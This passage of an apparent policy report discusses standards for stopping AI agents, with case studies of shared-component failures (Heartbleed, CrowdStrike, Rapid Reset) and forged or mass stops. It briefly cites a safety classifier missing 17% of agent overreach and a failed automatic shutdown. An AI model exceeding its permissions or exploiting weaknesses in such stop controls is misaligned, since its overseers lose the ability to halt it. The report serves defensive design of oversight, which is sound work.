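Some critics want to take the work away from standards bodies. At a March 2026 hearing, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that an accountable public body should write the standards behind EU law, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. One model for such a body was the US Access Board, which sets the accessibility rules under Section 508. But in 2017 the Access Board adopted W3C's accessibility guidelines instead of writing its own. So a public body can decide what the law requires and still use a technical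 text that industry helped to write.

Public conformance tests seem the most valuable safeguard, because they limit the damage if the others fail. Even if a vendor persuades a committee to adopt vague wording, a test on a simulated bank will still show how many payments an agent makes after a stop. Since 2017, the Linux Foundation's cloud computing arm has certified versions of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, using open tests that vendors run themselves and whose results anyone can see. For a stop standard, an independent tester should also repeat a sample of the tests, and users should have a say in choosing the pass marks.

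### Dividing the work

Different parts of the standard suit different venues. The Agentic AI Foundation is the obvious place to add a stop message to MCP and A2A, because it holds both protocols and their developers already work there. The signed approval and the identifier that follows a task from agent to agent also have to work outside those protocols, such as at a bank that uses neither. They fit better at the IETF, where taking part is free and anyone can appeal a decision. This division would not be new, since MCP already relies on OAuth, an IETF standard, for access to servers. W3C could specify how the stop control should look and how to make it accessible.

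CEN and CENELEC should set the maximum stopping time for a high-risk system if vendors are to get a presumption of conformity. They could refer to the open protocol for the messages and add the time limit. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules that would make this easier by allowing wider use of outside specifications and letting other standards organisations help where a need is urgent or specialised. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source advocate OpenForum Europe, predicts that open-source communities will benefit significantly. Small firms are less satisfied, and SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other small-business groups, calls for stronger representation.

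The proposal also aims to cut the average development time from six years to four. Four years is still long enough for eight MCP revisions, which is a good reason to keep message formats out of the European text.

Splitting the work between venues lets a company that loses an argument in one reopen it in another. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say this has happened between the European and international AI committees, and that groups that could afford to attend only one missed half the discussion. The organizations involved would need to agree at the start which of them settles each question.

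### What "open" should mean

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading the law outweighs the commercial interest in selling it. The Commission therefore had to disclose the four standards.

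CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) stressed that the ruling left copyright in place. The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only after the Official Journal has cited it, so drafts and minutes stay closed to the public. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. When the Commission replied in February 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any standard written for the AI Act.

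ISO and IEC resisted by suing the Commission in December 2024. They argued, among other things, that it had not properly assessed whether the public interest extends to international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). In April 2026 the Court of Justice extended the principle in a separate case, ruling that certain standards built into EU law must be available to the people and organisations the law affects, even if intellectual property rights protect them (Clarke-Williams, *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, 2026). The Commission's October proposal would write free access into legislation and create online repositories.

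Developers need to be able to reuse a protocol standard, not just read it for free. *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) supports "free readability" while upholding copyright. That is enough for a toy maker, who only has to read the limit on a chemical. But a developer has to copy field names and message definitions into software, publish that software and share test files with other vendors. If the licence allowed only reading, a vendor could study the stop message but might need permission to distribute code that responds to it.

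An open override standard should therefore let anyone read, copy and implement it without a fee, run its tests and publish the results. People who don't sell agents also need a way to change it, which requires public drafts and a public record of who proposed each change and who pays them. CEN and CENELEC come closest to this at public enquiry, when people can comment without joining their national body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025), but by then the committee has usually made the main choices. A public draft at the outset would let the firm object before vendor A and vendor B had built products around the text.

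## Limiting the damage of a shared flaw

Vendors who follow the same standard may also use the same code, because a vendor that has to add a stop function gains little by writing its own if a free one exists. A flaw in that code could make the stop fail in every product that uses it. Security researchers call this reliance on one component a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word this way, in 1997.

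A common protocol is only a set of messages and rules, so it doesn't have to create a monoculture. Vendors A and B could each write their own implementation (the software that follows those rules). A programming error in A's implementation wouldn't affect B's, but an error in the rules themselves would affect both.

### Five vendors and one component

Suppose five vendors each have a 2% chance in any year of a critical flaw in their stop function. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one vendor has a flaw is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all five do is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use the same component, either all of their stop functions have the flaw or none do.

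| | Five separate components | Three vendors share one, two share another | All five share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one vendor's stop fails | 9.6% | 4.0% | 2% |
| All five fail | About 3 in a billion | 0.04% | 2% |
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sharing leaves the expected number of failures at 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year, but they happen together, so incidents are less frequent and much larger.

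Whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Five failures at once probably do more than five times the harm of one, because firms can't move their work to another vendor and the same banks have to handle all the calls. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm would be about 0.11 units a year with separate components and 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 with a shared one. To match the separate components, the shared one would need a flaw rate of about 0.4%, roughly a fifth of the vendors' own rate.

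Sharing a component can even help the employee with the €4,800 invoice, whose stop has to pass through both A's software and B's. If A and B use separate components, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 4%, compared with 2% if they share one. Separate components help when they provide alternative routes. If the firm can stop the payment either through B or directly at the bank, and the two routes have nothing in common, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

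Real flaws are rarely independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Five vendors who misread the same vague sentence in a standard would also fail together, so the chance of a joint failure is between 3 in a billion and 2%.

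### Heartbleed: a bug in a common library

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and OpenSSL is a free library that implements it. In 2012 OpenSSL's developers released a "heartbeat" feature for testing whether a connection is still live. One computer sends some data and states its length, and the other sends the data back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the data it received. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys.

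*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) estimates that this flaw initially affected 24–55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular. The flaw was in OpenSSL's code, not in the TLS protocol. Other TLS libraries discarded the malformed request or didn't support heartbeats, so sites that used them were safe. Most websites had no use for heartbeats, but OpenSSL enabled them by default, and operators had to rebuild the library to remove them. An override library should therefore turn optional features off by default.

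The clean-up is a closer parallel to the case of agents. A site whose private key might have leaked had to replace the certificate that browsers use to check its identity and revoke the old one, much as a firm would revoke an agent's token. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that three weeks after the disclosure, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Dumitraș (2014), a co-author of that study, concludes that the process depended on manual work and was ill prepared for mass revocations.

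The issuers struggled too. Durumeric and colleagues report that they handled about as many revocations in three months as in the previous three years, and that Cloudflare alone paid $400,000 a month for the bandwidth to distribute the revocation lists. A token issuer may also be unable to cut off a million agents at once, even if it can cut off one in a second.

### CrowdStrike: an update that reached everyone

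Many large organisations run security software from the US company CrowdStrike, which sends it frequent updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Macs and Linux machines were unaffected.

As with Heartbleed, the cause was software reading past the end of its data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update made the software check a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it.

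Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because of who owned those devices. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports disruption at at least 759 US hospitals, where patients used 239 of the 1,098 affected services. The market share of a shared stop component is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

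Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not this kind of update. The company has since given them more control and now releases such updates in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected devices and stopped when they crashed, it would have damaged 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

Separate code would not protect agent vendors from this kind of failure if their products relied on the same live service. Five vendors with five implementations might still download from one server the list of people who may issue a stop. If that server sent out an empty list by mistake, it would disable all five stops.

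### Rapid Reset: a flaw in a cancel message

In August 2023, attackers began to exploit a weakness in the rules of HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to request web pages. The weakness was in the message a browser sends to cancel a request, for example when someone scrolls past an image before it loads. Servers commonly limit each connection to about 100 open requests. A cancelled request stops counting towards that limit at once, even if the server is still cleaning up after it. An attacker could therefore give a server unlimited work without exceeding the limit, by sending requests and immediately cancelling them.

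Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) describes an attack that peaked at 201 million requests a second, from only about 20,000 machines. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports a peak of 398 million at Google. Cloudflare believed that any product implementing HTTP/2 would be vulnerable, including every modern web server. The many independent implementations did not help, because they all followed the same rules.

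A stop standard could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a stopped task no longer counted towards an agent's limit while the software was still cancelling its bookings. An attacker could then start and stop tasks until the carrier's booking system collapsed. A stopped task should count towards the limit until its clean-up has finished.

### What the theory of monoculture adds

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against software monoculture. Nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows, so a malicious program that could infect one could infect most of the others. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against a vulnerability they all share. The paper proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

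The trade association that published the paper had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost his job at a consulting company after co-writing the paper.

Geer and colleagues paired their 50% limit with a requirement for standards-based interoperability, although they are sometimes read as opposing standardisation in general. Customers can change suppliers only if different products work together. Their argument is therefore a case for a common override protocol and against a single override library.

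The argument applies less strongly to a small component. The paper blamed much of the danger on the size and complexity of Windows, whereas a stop function might be short enough for a few people to review completely. A failure in the stop function also doesn't spread from machine to machine, but a forged stop command could, because the standard would require each agent to pass it on.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. In its model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's next choice. Its own judgement would be less accurate on average, but would provide an independent assessment.

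The paper proves that this can leave both firms worse off if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though they would hire better people in total if neither used it.

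This result doesn't apply to stops, because the firms compete for the same candidates, while B's stop works just as well when A's does too. The result is more relevant to classifiers that answer approval requests in place of a person. If A and B each used a classifier that missed 17% of cases of overreach, as the one behind Claude Code's auto mode did, and their errors were independent, both would miss the same case about 3% of the time. If they used the same classifier on the same information, both would miss the same 17% of cases, so the second check would add nothing.

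Even for hiring, the size of the loss is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

### Whether shared code gets fixed faster

Supporters of a common protocol argue that more people will examine it than would examine five private ones, and that a single fix can protect everyone. The three cases give this argument mixed support.

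Heartbleed suggests that even popular code may not get careful reviews. The flaw was in OpenSSL's published code for two years before anyone reported it. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught it, but OpenSSL received negligible funding even though most secure websites depended on it. Two teams found the flaw independently within two weeks of each other. All but five of the 100 most popular sites had fixed it within a day of the disclosure, but 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

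CrowdStrike's updates were private, so outsiders could not review the faulty one. Central control let the company withdraw it quickly, but computers that had already crashed often needed repair by hand. Roughly 99% of the Windows machines were back online after about ten days.

The response to Rapid Reset supports the argument best, although the weakness had been in a widely studied standard since 2015. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare shared what they knew and helped software makers prepare fixes before publishing the details. In August 2025 researchers disclosed a related attack, which makes the server cancel the requests itself. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *MadeYouReset* that it affected relatively few implementations, because the defences built in 2023 mostly worked against it too.

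A shared protocol therefore seems to help more reliably with fixing flaws than with finding them. It's hard to say whether private stop functions do worse, since outsiders can't examine them and a flaw in one vendor's product gets less news coverage. If vendors adopt a common stop library, they should at least pay for regular independent reviews, which nobody did for OpenSSL.

### Several implementations and a way to change version

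Durumeric and colleagues attribute two of the serious flaws that OpenSSL had documented over 13 years to weaknesses in the protocol, and the rest to implementation errors. Having several independent implementations would limit the damage from implementation errors. Requiring two before approving a standard helps at the start, but vendors may later all settle on the cheaper one. Large buyers could prevent this by applying Geer's 50% limit to the agents they buy.

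Version negotiation helps with flaws in the protocol itself. A's software lists the versions it supports, and B's software picks the newest version both support. If researchers find a flaw in version 3, both vendors can disable it and use version 2 until a fix is ready. Cloudflare did something similar during the Rapid Reset attacks, when it temporarily barred suspicious addresses from HTTP/2 but let them use the older HTTP/1, which didn't have the flaw.

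Attackers can also exploit negotiation. In the POODLE attack, which Google researchers published in October 2014, an attacker blocked a browser's attempts to connect until the browser fell back to an old, insecure form of encryption. A stop standard should therefore have both sides sign the list of versions they offered, so that neither can be tricked into using an older one. It should also set dates for retiring old versions.

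Two vendors may not support any of the same versions of the protocol, especially if it changes every six months as MCP does. The basic stop message should therefore keep the same form in every version, and only extras such as the report format should change.

Hasty fixes can cause new problems. During the attacks, Cloudflare reduced its limit on open requests to 64 without realising that many browsers assumed a limit of 100. When some pages sent 100 requests at once, Cloudflare's defences classified the browsers as attackers and cut them off. A vendor that tightens its stop function in an emergency should first test the change against other vendors' products.

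### A stop that doesn't use the protocol

If the whole protocol is unavailable, having several implementations or versions doesn't help, and the firm needs another way to stop the agent. It could phone the bank about the €4,800 payment, or have its email administrator suspend the account that a mail agent uses to send messages. OpenAI needed such an alternative when its automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

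The alternative must not depend on the same parts as the protocol. Suppose the protocol and the bank's website each have a 2% chance of not working when the employee needs them. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. If both also require the same login service, which is down 0.5% of the time, the employee cannot stop the agent about 0.54% of the time, more than ten times as often. A printed phone number costs almost nothing and avoids this problem, provided the bank has agreed beforehand how to identify the caller.

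### False and forged stops

A stop can also do harm by working when it shouldn't. In Poland, a "radio-stop" signal triggers the emergency brakes of trains within range. In August 2023 people sent false signals that stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The radio system had no encryption or authentication, and a security expert quoted in Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* thought $30 of equipment could send the signal. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that two men were accused of sending the signal three times in one morning.

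A simple fault had caused a much larger halt the year before, in March 2022, when electronic traffic control systems failed across Poland. The failure cancelled 457 trains and delayed 1,328. Zubrzycka-Wasil writes in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, for the state audit office, that it suspended traffic on about 80% of railways.

The same article reports that hackers hired by a repair company found that a train maker's software could immobilise trains that had spent more than ten days at locations matching rival workshops. The train maker was suspected of using this hidden stop against its competitors. An agent vendor with a secret stop could similarly disable the agents of customers who were about to leave. A standard should require every stop to leave a record that shows the customer who sent it.

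Stopping can itself be dangerous. More than 100 driverless taxis from one operator stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The cause was not known at the time. Halting a payments agent usually just delays a payment, but a taxi has to pull over and unlock its doors to stop safely.

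This complicates the rule that systems should fail closed. If every agent halts when it can't reach a central stop service, any outage of that service stops them all. That is acceptable for research jobs and for most payments. An agent that schedules hospital staff should instead switch to a limited mode, in which it keeps the current rota running, makes no changes and alerts a person.

### How many agents one command can reach

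A stop that can reach more agents should require stronger proof of identity. Suppose a vendor serves 10,000 firms with one agent each, and stopping the agents of more than 100 firms requires a second administrator. An attacker who steals one administrator's password could then stop at most 1% of the agents.

In a real emergency, this limit delays the full pause. If the second administrator takes three minutes to respond, the remaining 9,900 agents, each taking four actions a second, will take about 7.1 million actions before they are paused. A better arrangement would let one administrator pause all 10,000 agents immediately. If no second administrator confirmed the order within ten minutes, each firm could release its own agent. A forged order would then interrupt most firms only briefly, and no agent would restart without a person's decision.

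The vendor should exclude services such as the hospital's from the immediate pause and agree a separate procedure with whoever runs them.

### Regular drills

Stops are easy to neglect because people rarely use them. If a software update breaks a stop at a random moment, a firm that tests it once a year will take six months on average to find out, compared with about two weeks for a firm that tests monthly. A drill can be as simple as having the employee stop both agents during a harmless task while someone checks the bank's records for anything the agents did after the stop. Some drills should disable the protocol, so that people have to find the phone number and use it.

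Drills will miss flaws that appear only under attack. A server with the Heartbleed flaw answered ordinary heartbeats correctly, so no routine test would have revealed it. Drills also need to be large, because the certificate issuers who struggled after Heartbleed had handled smaller numbers of revocations for years. A token issuer could practise by revoking a million test tokens at once.

People also need to practise working without the agents. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes how a US hospital group has been revising its procedures for when clinicians have no internet access or electronic records and must write patient information on paper. A firm that relies on a purchasing agent should likewise make sure somebody can still match an invoice to an order and pay it by hand. Otherwise, a manager may hesitate to stop a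 faulty agent because nobody else can do its work.
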